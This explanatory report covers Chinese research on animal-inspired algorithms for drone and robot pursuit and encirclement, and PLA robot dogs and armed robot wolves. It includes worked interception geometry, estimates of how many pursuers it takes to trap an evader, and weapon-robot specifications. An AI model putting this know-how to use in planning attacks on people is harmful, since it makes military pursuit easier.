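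Comparing only the two coyote versions is more useful for judging the modifications. The self-adaptive version had the better average on 25 functions, the original on four, and they tied on F26. Ranks don't show the size of each improvement, however. The modification cut the average from 8,927 to 121 on F10 but only from 15.5 to 15.2 on F11, and both count as a gain of at least one place. Results on F11 typically varied by about 4 from run to run, so the difference there could easily be luck.

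Three of the four losses came on F1, F2 and F3, the only functions in the set with a single valley and no false low points. On F2 and F3 the self-adaptive version's average was at least three times the original's, probably because long jumps waste effort when the search only needs to keep going downhill. A landscape of mountains and radar stations has many false low points, so this is probably a good trade-off for a route planner.

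Center bias, the flaw that Kůdela found in a library version of the algorithm, is unlikely to explain the good results, because the designers of the competition that supplied the test functions moved the best answers away from the center. A bigger weakness is that Chen and Meng compared their algorithm with three familiar methods, all from before 2015, and not with CMA-ES or the competition's leading entries. Their results are decent evidence that the modifications improved the coyote optimization algorithm, but much weaker evidence that a drone operator should choose the modified version.

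### Robots, weather, data and power grids

Huang and colleagues reorganized the packs into an elite group and several general groups, and had the better coyotes lead the worse ones in the general groups. They also changed when the program rejects bad moves. The original algorithm checks each coyote as soon as it has moved, so a coyote that moves early in a round can affect its packmates' later moves in the same round. Their version chooses which new positions to keep only after the whole group has moved.

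They compared this version with seven other algorithms in simulations on four maps and reported that it searched widely, converged fast and gave stable results. Four maps is a small test, and a planner can do well on a map without dealing with mud, stairs or a faulty sensor. A robot dog or a wheeled delivery robot could follow a path planned this way, but the robot dog would need separate software to move its legs.

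The drone in the weather paper has to carry out several tasks at different places while clouds move around. The method first uses the changing clouds to estimate how risky each destination is, and treats this risk as a safety constraint. The coyote optimization algorithm then searches for the most valuable set of decisions that satisfies the constraint, and the program converts the best solution into a list of coordinates. In simulation, the resulting path satisfied the constraints with the lowest penalty. Drones that inspect pipelines or survey crops would face a similar problem, as would military reconnaissance drones.

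Zhang and colleagues at Henan Normal University used the algorithm for clustering, which divides data points into groups of similar members and involves no vehicle. Each coyote, or candidate answer, can be a list of group centers, scored by the total distance from each point to its nearest center. With three groups and two measurements per point, a coyote would be a list of six numbers. The Liaoning team's problem has three scores, which are fuel cost, power loss and emissions. Lowering one may raise another, so their version looks for a range of good compromises. They tested it on standard grid models with 30 and 57 connection points, and it ranked first in six cases.

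Engineers have also used the coyote optimization algorithm to detect faults in rolling bearings, the rings of balls or rollers that let a shaft turn smoothly. This work appears in *A New Method Based on Time-Varying Filtering Intrinsic Time-Scale Decomposition* and *Rolling Bearing Fault Diagnosis Based on Refined Composite Multi-Scale Approximate Entropy*. Both papers sometimes call the coyotes "wolves" when describing the algorithm. This may be a translation error, because the Chinese word for coyote, *jiaolang*, literally means something like "wolf of the outskirts". Readers who see wolves mentioned in an English version of Chinese research may therefore need to check which animal and which algorithm the researchers meant.

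### The search for a coyote that chases

None of these applications involves pursuit. Chinese-language searches for coyotes together with drones, mobile robots and drone patents found no machine that chases a target, nor did English-language searches for coyotes together with boats, robots, task allocation and patents. But the searches didn't include the Chinese terms for encirclement, pursuit, boats, ground vehicles or task allocation, so they may have missed a paper about one.

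The nearest result was a May 2024 Chinese patent document by Peng, Song and colleagues, *Multi-unmanned ship cooperative hunting method, computer equipment and storage medium*. It concerns several unmanned ships that hunt together, and its catalog summary doesn't mention coyotes. The word "hunting" doesn't necessarily indicate an animal model, because translators often use it for *weibu*, "surround and capture", which Chinese roboticists commonly write for what English-speaking engineers would call encirclement.

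A program could easily use the coyote optimization algorithm to plan an encirclement. For four boats around a target, each candidate solution could be a list of eight numbers, two coordinates for each boat. The score could penalize wide gaps between the boats and long travel times, and the program could search again every few seconds as the target moved. All the knowledge of how to trap the target would come from the score, so the boats would pursue it in much the same way if the program used particle swarm optimization instead.

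Researchers usually shorten the coyote optimization algorithm to COA, but the coati and crayfish optimization algorithms have the same initials. For example, *CMRLCCOA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses an algorithm based on the coati, a long-nosed relative of the raccoon, to plan paths for hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. It could be mistaken for Chinese coyote research because its title contains "COA", it adds Lévy flights as Chen and Meng did, and it comes mainly from a Chinese university.

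None of the known applications fully matches the *Wall Street Journal*'s sentence. According to Inbox.lv's account, the adjusted algorithms improved how well unmanned systems cooperate. Chen and Meng's abstract describes route planning for a drone and doesn't mention a group, and the mobile robot and the drone in uncertain weather also seem to work alone. Josh Chin, who wrote the Journal's article, may have seen a different coyote paper, or "cooperate" may be a loose summary of research on several kinds of problem. Either way, the coyote optimization algorithm remains the best explanation of the Journal's use of the word "coyote".

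### What a university's defense ties can show

The Seven Sons, including Beijing Institute of Technology, answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also supervises the agency that regulates China's defense industry. They do military research as well as a lot of civilian engineering. A useful method developed at one of them therefore has a more direct route to a weapons program than one developed elsewhere. This is a reason to pay attention to Chen and Meng's work, but it would apply equally to a paper on batteries or traffic lights from the same campus.

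The authors' specialties are somewhat more specific evidence. Meng works on guidance and control for *feixingqi*, a Chinese word for flight vehicles that covers missiles and spacecraft as well as aircraft. That expertise could be useful in military projects. But the paper's first author was a master's student, and adapting a recent metaheuristic to a standard planning problem is a common student project. Beijing Institute of Technology's own record lists only six citations for the paper.

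In 2022, *Systems Engineering and Electronics*, the journal where Chen and Meng published that year, also ran three papers whose titles state a military purpose. They cover coordinated ground attack by several drones, tactics for drone reconnaissance, and decision-making for drones in combat between sea and air forces. The same volume includes a paper on measuring the height of vegetation with radar on a small drone. Chen and Meng's title and abstract mention no enemy, weapon or mission. Since contributors to the journal were evidently free to state a military purpose, this counts a little against Chen and Meng having a specifically military one, though an army could still use a general method.

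Their references are consistent with both military and civilian use. They include theses from two more of the Seven Sons, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics and Harbin Engineering University, and a study of drone routes in disaster areas. A planner that keeps a drone away from radar can also keep it away from a wildfire. The two uses would differ in the score, particularly in whether the dangers on the map are missile batteries or storms.

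Funding would be better evidence than an affiliation, because a sponsor usually pays for something it wants. The journal's online entry for Chen and Meng's paper lists no sponsor, which leaves open whether the military funded the work. The omission is not a sign of secrecy, since student work often has no grant of its own. Zhang and colleagues name two civilian funders: the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main source of money for basic research, and a program for universities in Henan province. Civilian funding fits the paper's subject, data clustering.

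Even civilian funding shows only why researchers did the work, not who uses it afterward. The military can read Zhang and colleagues' article as easily as anyone else can. Research with obvious military uses also comes from outside the "Seven Sons" universities. Xi'an University of Technology, the main institution behind the coati paper on hypersonic vehicles, isn't one of the seven, and a co-author, Abdelazim Hussien, works at Linköping University in Sweden.

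## How do Chinese researchers model pursuit, and on which animals?

Chinese studies that model drone pursuit on animals mostly use hawks and wolves as the hunters and pigeons as the prey. None found so far uses coyotes. Beihang University did the best-known work, including the hawk and dove test that opened the *Wall Street Journal*'s article. Other Chinese researchers model pursuit without copying animals, by predicting where a target will go or by training simulated drones through practice.

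### Chasing, intercepting and surrounding

The pursuit-evasion problem is to work out how one or more pursuers can catch an evader. In its simplest form, each pursuer and the evader is a point that moves on a flat, empty surface and can turn instantly. Suppose a pursuer that moves at 6 meters per second starts 10 meters from an evader that moves at 4 meters per second.

If the evader runs straight away, the gap closes by 2 meters every second, so the chase ends after 5 seconds. If the evader runs at a right angle to the line between them, the chase time depends on how the pursuer steers. A pursuer that always heads for the evader's current position follows a curve and catches it in 3 seconds. One that heads for the point where their paths will meet runs in a straight line and catches it in about 2.2 seconds.

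Each direction the evader could choose has its own meeting point, and together these points form a circle. It has a radius of 12 meters, and its center lies 8 meters beyond the evader, on the side away from the pursuer. The evader can reach any point inside the circle first. Two points on the edge are easy to check. At the point 4 meters from the evader toward the pursuer, both arrive after 1 second. At the point 20 meters from the evader on the far side, both arrive after 5 seconds, since the pursuer has 30 meters to cover. For a pursuer of speed u, an evader of speed v and a starting distance d:

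radius = d × u × v / (u² − v²)

distance from evader to center = d × v² / (u² − v²)

An evader can keep turning, but it can't leave the original circle if the pursuer immediately heads for the new meeting point after every turn. A single defender can therefore protect anything outside the circle. If the evader is attacking a base 15 meters away, in the direction directly away from the pursuer, the base is inside the circle and the evader gets there first. If the base is 15 meters to the evader's side, it's outside the circle and the pursuer can cut the evader off.

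If the speeds are swapped, the pursuer is slower and the circle surrounds the pursuer instead. The evader can escape by running in any direction that misses the circle. At any distance, the circle covers about 84 degrees of the evader's view, because the sine of half that angle equals the ratio of the speeds, 4/6. Four evenly spaced pursuers would cover about 336 of the 360 degrees, so it takes five to block every straight escape route. If the evader is twice as fast as its pursuers, it takes six.

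These numbers are only a starting point. A fast evader can feint toward one pursuer and slip through the gap that opens elsewhere. But walls and obstacles that block some escape routes can greatly reduce the number of pursuers required, as can a net or gun that lets a pursuer succeed from a distance.

Pursuers that are only as fast as their prey may need partners or walls to catch it. *Cooperative coevolution of real predator robots and virtual robots* (Sun, Lyu and Shi, 2019) describes prey that escapes when nearly surrounded and keeps running north. In open space, predators of the same speed never catch it. Many studies avoid this problem by simulating a world in which a robot that leaves at one edge reappears at the opposite one, so the predators can go around the other way. Sun and colleagues, who worked at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, considered this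 unrealistic and used a grid with walls.

They also turned encirclement into a score that a computer can improve. The prey should be inside the shape formed by the outermost predators, the predators should be close to it and evenly spread around it, and no robots should collide. Particle swarm optimization then tries positions near each predator and moves the predator toward the best one. In this case a metaheuristic plans the pursuit, as the coyote optimization algorithm could for a group of boats. The "real" robots in the paper's title move on a simulated grid of 30 by 30 squares, and are called "real" only to distinguish them from the "virtual" robots, which are trial positions.

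### Hawks against pigeons

In the hawk and dove test, defending drones that picked out the most vulnerable attacker won five to nothing in 5.3 seconds. According to Inbox.lv, Duan Haibin led the modeling, and the research received a patent in April 2024.

Neither Inbox.lv nor BGR gives the drones' speeds, their starting distance, the definition of a kill or the number of runs. The short time suggests the two sides started close together, since two drones flying straight at each other at 20 meters per second each would close only 212 meters in 5.3 seconds. If there was only one run, the five-to-nothing result could be luck. Duan's team also presumably designed both sides, so the result could mean the hawks were good or the doves were poor.

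*Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* (2023), which Duan's group published a few months before the patent, provides more detail, though it may not describe the same test. Ruan, Sun and colleagues study a contest in which attackers try to reach a target and defenders try to stop them. They based the defenders' attack tactics and pursuit strategies on how hawks hunt, and the attackers' movement on how pigeons fly home in a group. The pigeon comparison makes some sense, since an attacking drone also has a fixed destination.

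Ruan and colleagues simulate aircraft that can move along three axes and rotate around all three, which is more realistic than treating them as points on a plane. The rules produce a simple command, such as accelerating in a certain direction, and a converter turns it into commands for the simulated aircraft. The researchers then use interception times to map where each side wins. The map extends the circle from the example above to aircraft, with lines joining the places that take equally long to reach. Each drone makes its own decisions, which should help the method work for large swarms.

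Ruan and colleagues report that their method did better than leading alternatives on win rate, number of captures and activity time. This comparison is more informative than the 5.3 seconds because it tests the hawk rules against other ways of defending a target, but it doesn't show that the hawk rules caused the improvement. Showing that would require replacing the hawk-inspired rule for choosing targets with a plain one, such as attacking whichever drone can be intercepted soonest, and leaving everything else the same.

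A working method also has to spread the defenders out. If all five hawks went after the most vulnerable dove and judged vulnerability in the same way, they might all chase the same one while the other four doves flew on to the target. One way to prevent this might be to lower an attacker's priority once another defender is chasing it.

An earlier Beihang University patent, *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster cooperative confrontation control method* (2021), with Duan as first inventor, describes a different way to choose moves. In its example, a MATLAB simulation, 50 red drones defend a base against 50 blue drones. The program builds a payoff matrix, a table of how well each red choice would do against each blue choice. It then uses the matrix to calculate a mixed strategy for each side, which gives the probability of choosing each move.

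Suppose a defender has to cover either the left or the right before seeing which way an attacker will go. If it covers the correct side, it intercepts 90% of the time. If it covers the left and the attacker goes right, it intercepts 30% of the time, and if it covers the right and the attacker goes left, 50%. A defender that always covered the right would succeed only 50% of the time against an attacker that noticed the pattern. If it instead covers the left 40% of the time and the right 60%, it intercepts 66% of the time whichever way the attacker goes. These numbers are invented, but the patent's method relies on the same principle, and this step needs no animal model.

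The 2021 patent is clearly meant for military use, since its background section discusses combat missions in which drones could replace crewed aircraft. Its date also shows that the hawk and pigeon idea was at least three years old when the patent in the Journal's article appeared.

The group developed the idea further in *Multi-UAV grouping confrontation game method imitating the pursuit evasion behavior* (Tong, Duan and Wei, 2024), which treats the fight as a differential game, in which both sides adjust their movements continuously. The method centers on a value function, which gives the outcome from any arrangement of the drones if both sides play their best. This function quickly becomes unmanageable as drones are added. Describing one pursuer and one evader by position and velocity in three dimensions takes 12 numbers, and describing ten drones takes 60. This is probably why the paper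 divides the drones into groups. A newer Beihang University project, *仿鹰群合作狩猎的无人机协同抓取控制* (2026), concerns drones that grasp objects together, modeled on hawks that hunt in groups. Beijing's natural science foundation, a civilian funder, sponsors it.

Translation makes this research look more varied than it is. The Chinese word *ying* can mean a hawk or an eagle, and *ge* can mean a pigeon or a dove, so the same project may appear in English under any combination of these. The "hawk-dove game" in Western textbooks is a different model, in which hawks and doves are aggressive and peaceful members of one species that compete for food or territory, and neither hunts the other.

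The word "coyote" appears in this literature as the name of an American drone. *Development status and key technologies of cooperative control of bird-inspired UAV swarms* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists American swarm projects and notes that a Coyote drone shot down a swarm of ten drones in July 2021. Duan is a co-author, and the email address given for He belongs to the PLA's Army Engineering University.

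### Wolf packs that share what they see

*UAV swarm containment control inspired by spatial interaction mechanism of wolf-pack foraging* (Zhang, Duan and Fan, 2022) addresses swarms in which interference has left some drones unable to detect the target. These drones depend on their neighbors to find their own places around it, so the swarm's members have different roles.

Simulated wolves need only two rules to surround their prey. Each one approaches until it reaches a safe distance, then moves away from any other wolf that is also at that distance. The wolves end up spread around the prey without a plan to encircle it. Control engineers express such rules as artificial attractions and repulsions, which act on each drone somewhat like springs.

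Zhang, Duan and Fan made these forces depend on where wolves usually position themselves during a hunt. They derived their model from empirical data, so it is more plausibly based on animal behavior than the coyote optimization algorithm is. They combined it with a "target observer", a program that lets a drone estimate the position of a target it can't detect. The design strengthens the links between drones with poor information and those with reliable information.

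Suppose two drones can detect an intruder 100 meters to the east, while a third has lost it and estimates that it is at 60 meters. If the third drone repeatedly moves its estimate halfway toward its neighbors' figure, the estimate goes from 60 to 80, 90 and 95 meters. A fourth drone that receives estimates only from the third will catch up a little later. The third and fourth drones can then take up positions around the intruder without detecting it themselves. The paper's observer is more elaborate but serves the same purpose.

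The tests, all simulations, showed stable control and less need for every drone to have good sensors. But the method still depends on communication, the weak point of current swarms. In the example, the fourth drone's estimate would soon be out of date if it lost contact with the third.

The wolf model paper lists China's state aircraft manufacturer among its institutions. *2025年无人机热点回眸* (2026), a review of the year's drone research by Duan, Mei and colleagues, lists Fan, one of the paper's authors, under the manufacturer's Shenyang design institute, which develops fighter jets. A military aircraft designer therefore took part in the research, though this doesn't show that anyone has put the wolf model into an aircraft.

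Another Beihang paper, *Multi-population parallel wolf pack algorithm for task assignment of UAV swarm* (Lu, Ma and Wang, 2021), uses wolves very differently, in a metaheuristic that decides which drone should do which task. Here a wolf is one complete assignment, much as a coyote in the coyote optimization algorithm can be one complete route. With eight tasks, a wolf could be a list of eight drone numbers. The researchers split the wolves into groups that search at the same time, and put the better ones into an additional elite group. They tested the algorithm on problems with 8, 30 and 150 dimensions.

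This algorithm uses its wolves to improve lists, and their positions are unrelated to where the drones fly. In the study by Zhang, Duan and Fan, the wolf model directly determines how the drones move around a target. Both papers come from Beihang and mention wolf packs and UAV swarms in their titles, so someone who read only the titles could easily assume that both were about hunting.

### Planning an encirclement without an animal

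Researchers who don't copy animals often start by predicting the target's path, so that the pursuers can go to where it will be. If an intruder's positions at one-second intervals are 0, 2 and 5 meters, a straight line through the last two puts it at 8 meters a second later. A parabola through all three gives 9 because it accounts for the acceleration.

In *Hierarchical planning and control for multi-UAV cooperative encirclement in complex environments*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fit curves in this way and correct each prediction using recent errors. Their program then places five points in a circle around the predicted position, 72 degrees apart. Turning the circle changes how far each drone must fly, so the program looks for the angle at which the group uses the least energy. Once the drones have formed the circle, they move together and escort the intruder to a chosen area.

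Chu and colleagues say they aim to control drones that enter restricted airspace without permission. They assume that the intruder will continue along its predicted curve for a short time, which is reasonable for a lost hobby drone but not for one that reacts to its pursuers. They report routes 21.9% and 11.9% shorter than another planning method's in two settings, but they don't report how often an intruder would escape.

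The MATLAB simulation is also far removed from real flight. It models fixed-wing drones, which have to keep moving forward to stay in the air, in an area 15 meters square, all at the same height and with a minimum spacing of 18 centimeters. It is also unclear why the program fits a cubic curve, which has four unknown coefficients, to a window of three points, which are too few to determine a unique cubic. The program may count the points differently from how the paper describes, or one of the numbers may be a misprint.

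In *Countermeasures against uncooperative drones based on swarm encirclement* (2024), Zong, Dong and colleagues at Beihang predict an intruder's path with a different type of smooth curve. Their formation has to keep the target in view and can change shape to fit through narrow gaps. They aim to recover the intruder safely but have so far tested the method only in simulation. They cite the hawk and pigeon paper by Ruan and colleagues, so they knew of the animal model but chose to plan the encirclement directly.

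Another approach is to cover every place the target could reach. In *无人飞行器集群自主控制专题序言*, the preface to a journal's special issue on drone swarms, Duan describes how a team at the China Changfeng institute does this. The team represents the region that a fast, agile target can reach as a cone, then steers several aircraft so that together they can respond to any turn the target makes. The aircraft keep this coverage high early on, then focus on reducing the distance by which they miss. The institute develops air-defense missiles, and "miss distance" is a missile engineer's term, so the pursuing aircraft are probably missiles or something similar.

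*AMBUSH* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026, mainly at Peking University) describes a planned method in which a team of slow pursuers uses obstacles to trap an evader. The program divides the team into attackers and hiders and looks for "gates", the gaps between obstacles through which the evader could escape. Attackers guard the gates and drive the evader toward corners where hiders wait out of sight. To choose an arrangement, the program simulates how the possible ones might play out, spending more time on those that look promising. A neural network speeds this up by estimating the results. *AMBUSH* mentions that animals hunt in groups and ambush prey, but it doesn't model any particular species.

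In simulation, pursuers moving at 1 meter per second in an area 10 meters square had to get within 40 centimeters of an evader moving at 1.6 meters per second. Teams of two, three, four and five pursuers succeeded in every trial. The average time fell from 15.7 seconds with two pursuers to 10.1 with five, though adding the fifth barely reduced it.

Chen and colleagues ran only five trials per setting, so these perfect scores are weak evidence that the method is reliable. A method that fails 30% of the time would still succeed in all five trials about one time in six. They also report that the neural network raised the capture rate by 25%. That matches a rise from 80% to 100% in their hardest setting, which is one more capture in five trials.

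Human opponents did much better than the simulated ones. When the person controlling the evader had only a limited view, the pursuers succeeded 60% of the time. When the person could see everything, the pursuers succeeded 40% of the time against an evader 1.2 times as fast as they were, 20% at 1.6 times and never at twice their speed. An ambush works only if the evader doesn't know where the hiders are. The pursuers had a complete map and always knew the evader's position. An enemy with a reconnaissance drone overhead could take away much of their advantage.

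### Letting the pursuers learn

In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions in simulation and gradually favors those that earn a higher reward. The designers decide what to reward, but they don't write rules for the pursuit. Li, Zhou and colleagues used this method to train drones at the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology, another of the Seven Sons (*Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit*, 2026). The drones earned rewards for closing in on the evader, keeping a suitable distance from each other and approaching from different angles. They lost points for every moment that passed and for getting too close to obstacles.

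Each drone scans its surroundings with a laser and combines the result with a prediction of the evader's path and its teammates' positions. In simulation, the pursuers flew at 0.8 meters per second in a circular arena 18 meters across, and had to come within 1.4 meters of the evader. The results for an evader twice as fast show how much a partner or an obstacle can help:

| Number of obstacles | Success with one pursuer | Success with two pursuers |
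|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 48% | 98% |
| 6 | 65% | 97% |
| 9 | 72% | 95% |

By the earlier calculation, it would take six pursuers on an open plane to close off every straight escape route from an evader this fast. Two were enough here because the drones learned to corner the evader against the arena wall and because the capture distance of 1.4 meters was generous. Obstacles helped a single pursuer by trapping the evader, but they mostly hindered two pursuers. The evader followed fixed rules, so these results don't show how the drones would perform against one that learned from its escapes or had a human pilot.

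Li and colleagues also flew two pursuers against one evader outdoors, with no further training. The pursuers used their own lasers and computers to avoid obstacles, and closed in on the evader from both sides. The evader shared its position whenever the pursuers would have been able to see it, so the test left out one of the hardest parts of a real pursuit. The team also added an artificial wall to the laser data to recreate the arena. The flights are good evidence that the drones can coordinate around real obstacles, but not that they can find and track an enemy.

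Drones that learn to pursue a target don't always surround it. In simulations for *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three pursuers seldom formed a circle. One usually sped up to make the first attempt while the other two hung back, ready to try again if it missed. The evader was learning too, and became good at dodging. It also had to stay in a small space near the middle of the arena, which may have made encirclement unnecessary. Li and colleagues' drones did spread out around the evader, but they were rewarded for doing so. Neither result is evidence that encirclement is always the best way to hunt.

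According to DroneXL's *china drone swarm hunts through jamming* (2026), researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University, also one of the Seven Sons, report a 100% kill rate in simulation for a swarm that keeps hunting after an enemy has jammed its radios and blinded its cameras. DroneXL recommends heavy skepticism about that number. It depends on how well the simulated enemy fights, as does the hawks' five-to-nothing win.

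Duan's 2025 review suggests that the field is moving toward machine learning. Duan and colleagues write that reinforcement learning now helps drone swarms search together and share resources. They also write that Ullah and others used a neural network to plan encirclements over cities, but the title they list for that paper is about detecting anomalies in surveillance video. They may have cited the wrong paper, so this example is weak evidence of the trend.

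Some researchers combine learning with animal models. *Bionic Behavior Modeling Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms* covers several ways of doing this, which suit different swarm sizes and missions. In the simplest, an animal model could supply the rules while learning sets the numbers in them, such as how strongly a drone should avoid its neighbors. The review also identifies remaining problems, including drones that perceive the same surroundings differently and decisions that people find hard to interpret.

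### Which of these methods have run on ground robots?

No published work shows the hawk or wolf models controlling a ground robot. The clearest ground test in this group is a small part of the work by Chu and colleagues. They trained a program to avoid moving obstacles, partly from examples of a person steering with a keyboard, and tried it on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot common in teaching and research. A single robot drove to a target while avoiding obstacles, but it wasn't chasing anything. They tested the encirclement only in simulation.

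Chen and colleagues went further by testing their ambush method on physical robots against human-controlled evaders. The method plans movement on a flat surface and includes a controller for wheeled robots, so it would suit ground patrols. It relies on corners and gaps, which are much more common in streets and buildings than in open sky.

A robot dog could in principle follow the same plan if the plan allowed for the time the robot needs to turn. Some researchers train four-legged robots directly on pursuit, so the robots learn to chase and to control their legs at the same time.

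## What robot dogs does China's military have, and what have they been shown doing?

The PLA has publicly used robot dogs, many of them commercial models from the Chinese company Unitree, and armed robot wolves from a state-owned weapons maker. State media have shown these robots scouting, carrying supplies, firing rifles and moving ahead of infantry in mock assaults. No footage or document found so far shows one chasing a person or vehicle on its own. None connects the robots to coyotes or to a model of any other animal's behavior.

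Nearly all the evidence comes from Chinese state media, manufacturers and PLA social media accounts, which have an interest in making the robots look good. Footage of a drill is decent evidence that a robot can cross the terrain shown and fire a gun. It is much weaker evidence about autonomy, because a robot that chooses its own route looks the same on video as one that a soldier is steering off camera.

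### The rifle-carrying robot dog of 2024

On May 25, 2024, CCTV released video of a robot dog carrying and firing an automatic rifle during the PLA's exercise with Cambodia. Shane (2024), in *Chinese military’s rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress*, gives its weight as 110 pounds (50 kilograms), which matches the heavier of the two robots Janes described. A Chinese military spokesman said it could "serve as a new member in our urban combat operations" and perform many tasks autonomously. Shane doesn't report which tasks, or who was controlling the robot when it fired.

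The following month, the US House of Representatives amended its annual defense bill to require a Pentagon assessment of "the threat of rifle-toting robot dogs used by China". No member objected, though the amendment still had to survive negotiations with the Senate. The amendment suggests that members of the House were worried, but it isn't evidence of what the robot could do.

The robot's maker is less certain than many articles suggest. Singleton and colleagues write that rifle-equipped versions of Unitree's Go2, a commercially available robot dog, have appeared in PLA exercises. But a Go2 weighs about 15 kilograms, which matches the lighter robot in Cambodia, so the one with the rifle was probably a larger model, perhaps Unitree's B1.

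### The robot wolves and their maker

The maker of the robot wolves began research on four-legged combat robots in 2020 and showed the first ones at a Chinese arms show in late 2022, according to Asia News Network's *China’s robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* (2026), a reprint of a *China Daily* article. A blog post on the portal China.com (2026) dates the robots' first live demonstration to the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. On September 3, 2025, they passed through Tiananmen Square in the PLA's parade, in a formation of unmanned ground weapons.

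Accounts disagree about who makes the robots. Inbox.lv, relaying the *Wall Street Journal* article, names China South Industries Group. *China Daily* names the Automation Research Institute in Mianyang, Sichuan, and places it under China North Industries Group, the country's biggest maker of land weapons. Both link their robots to the September 2025 parade, so they probably describe the same machines. The institute may have moved from one state conglomerate to the other, or one account may have the wrong parent company.

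Zeng Kan, the project manager in Mianyang, describes three models: Yuxue for attack, Anying for reconnaissance and Jidi for carrying supplies. They can climb steps 30 centimeters high and work at an altitude of 5,000 meters. The available weapons include automatic rifles, grenade launchers and very small missiles. After receiving a mission, a robot maps its surroundings, plans a route and avoids obstacles by itself. After it locks onto a target, it sends the information to a human controller and waits for permission to fire.

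Zeng was promoting the robots to foreign buyers, so these are sales figures. Other published numbers are broadly similar:

| Robot and source | Weight | Load | Top speed | Endurance | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dog with rifle, 2024 (Shane) | 50 kg | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Robot wolf, maker's figures (Asia News Network) | Not given | 25 kg | 15 km/h | At least 2 hours | Targets hundreds of meters away |
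| Robot wolf, China.com blog post | About 70 kg | 20 kg | Not given | About 3 hours | Operates up to 2 km away |

The robot wolf's top speed is 15 kilometers per hour, or about 4.2 meters per second. A fit person can outrun it for a short distance, and so can almost any vehicle over a longer one. It would therefore be slower than its target in many chases and would need partners, walls that block the target's escape, or a weapon with some range, though in a city it might have all three.

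The operating radius of 2 kilometers is oddly short for a robot with a three-hour battery. Even at a walking pace of 4 kilometers per hour, it could go 6 kilometers out and come back. The blog post doesn't explain the figure, but the limit may come from the radio link. If so, the robot has to stay in touch with an operator or with another robot that can relay the signal.

### Robots in front of the infantry

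Robot wolves appeared in army drills several months before the parade. *China Reveals Robot Wolves* (2025), from the news site DefenseMirror, describes a July 2025 exercise by two motorized infantry companies of the 76th Group Army as the robots' first public deployment. A soldier who took part described commanding and operating one, so at least that robot had a human operator. The exercise may not have been the first deployment, because *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* (Younten, 2026) lists an armed robot wolf in a mountain drill in southern Xinjiang on March 30, 2025.

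A later CCTV video showed the 72nd Group Army sending a pack of robot dogs ahead of its troops in a mock beach landing, according to The Jerusalem Post. Wang Rui, a brigade commander, said the robots absorb the first wave of enemy fire, which opens a safe corridor for the infantry. The article calls them "autonomous ground machines", but its details don't support that description, since a remotely controlled robot could absorb fire just as well. Each robot weighs 70 kilograms, carries 20 kilograms and can fire at targets up to 100 meters away, according to the article.

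The most detailed claims about control come from *Unmanned Competition*, a March 2026 CCTV documentary. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military reveals drone wolf pack capable of swarm operations* reports that the robots coordinate directly with each other, so one soldier can control a group without managing each robot's movements. EMSNow's repost of the article lists voice commands, a "tactical glove" and a controller as ways to give orders. eWeek's *China Unveils Rifle-Armed Robot Dog ‘Wolf Packs’ for AI Warfare* (2026) adds that the robots are supposed to share sensor data.

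If this is accurate, the soldier chooses the task and the robots plan some of their own movement. The planning could be quite simple. For example, a soldier might mark a building on a map, and software could send one robot to each of its four corners by a different street. Even this would save the soldier a lot of work, and the robots wouldn't need to process any information about an enemy.

CGTN's *Chinese army tests human-unmanned team tactics in urban warfare drill* (2026) also describes drones and ground robots leading "breach-and-assault operations" in a mock city to reduce the danger to soldiers. It names no manufacturer or unit and gives no specifications. Footage of the robots leading an assault with soldiers behind them became widely known in July 2026. The blogger Mario Nawfal posted it on X on July 27 and wrote that this was happening in Chinese drills "right now". The Ukrainian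 outlet 24 Kanal (2026) traced the footage to CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, which had published it on April 19.

24 Kanal points out that the video doesn't reveal how autonomous the robots are, and that no public source confirms that the robots choose targets or decide when to shoot. The picture at the top of the outlet's article is AI-generated, based on the video, and without its caption it could easily be mistaken for a photo of a real robot dog.

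On August 9, 2026, the PLA's news site published even less informative footage, China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026). According to the video's one-sentence description, army troops train alongside "new unmanned combat systems like robot dogs and macro drones" ("macro" is perhaps a slip for "micro"). The description omits the robots' maker, weight and speed, and who controls them.

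Some uses are unarmed. Xinhua's *China, Laos use drones, robot dogs in "Peace Train-2026" medical exercise* (2026) reports that in a medical exercise in Laos in September 2026, robot dogs scouted disaster sites while drones searched from above and tracked vehicles carried away people playing casualties.

### The December 2026 footage

On December 3, 2026, CCTV's military channel released film of a humanoid "robot soldier" working with three robot wolves. It appeared shortly before the Zhuhai air show, which opens on December 7. People's Daily's Japanese edition (2026) reports that an operator wears a control device and the humanoid copies the operator's movements. The wolves accompany the humanoid, scout and shoot.

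In one scene, a robot wolf with an explosive charge on its back creeps forward. The humanoid crouches behind cover more than ten meters back and sends it commands through an onboard communication link, according to a second blog post on China.com (2026). If the humanoid was under remote control at the time, a person presumably gave the orders and the humanoid acted partly as a relay. The post says the wolf is cheap enough to blow up along with its target. The post deserves some caution because it also describes crowds around the humanoid at the air show three days before the show was due to open.

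People's Daily justifies the humanoid by saying that four-legged robots struggle with doors, stairs, vehicle hatches and control panels. This is hard to reconcile with Zeng's claim that robot wolves climb stairs easily. Both claims promote a robot, and how well four-legged robots climb may depend on the stairs. The South Korean outlet iNews24 (2026) reports that CCTV filmed at a weapons test site and that outsiders do not know whether combat units have received the humanoid.

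### How many units have them?

Younten makes the strongest case that robot dogs are now ordinary army equipment. The study covers the Western Theatre Command, which is responsible for the border with India, and finds robots in all four of its major army formations. A table in the study lists nine events from September 2024 to April 2026, in which robots carried supplies on the plateau, scouted at 5,300 meters, cleared mines and fired weapons. In April 2026, a unit in Tibet tested a robot dog with a loudspeaker-like device meant to drive hidden opponents into the open with sound.

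This robot drives people out of hiding, much as a beater on a hunt makes noise to drive game toward someone else. Younten doesn't describe the robot following anyone who fled.

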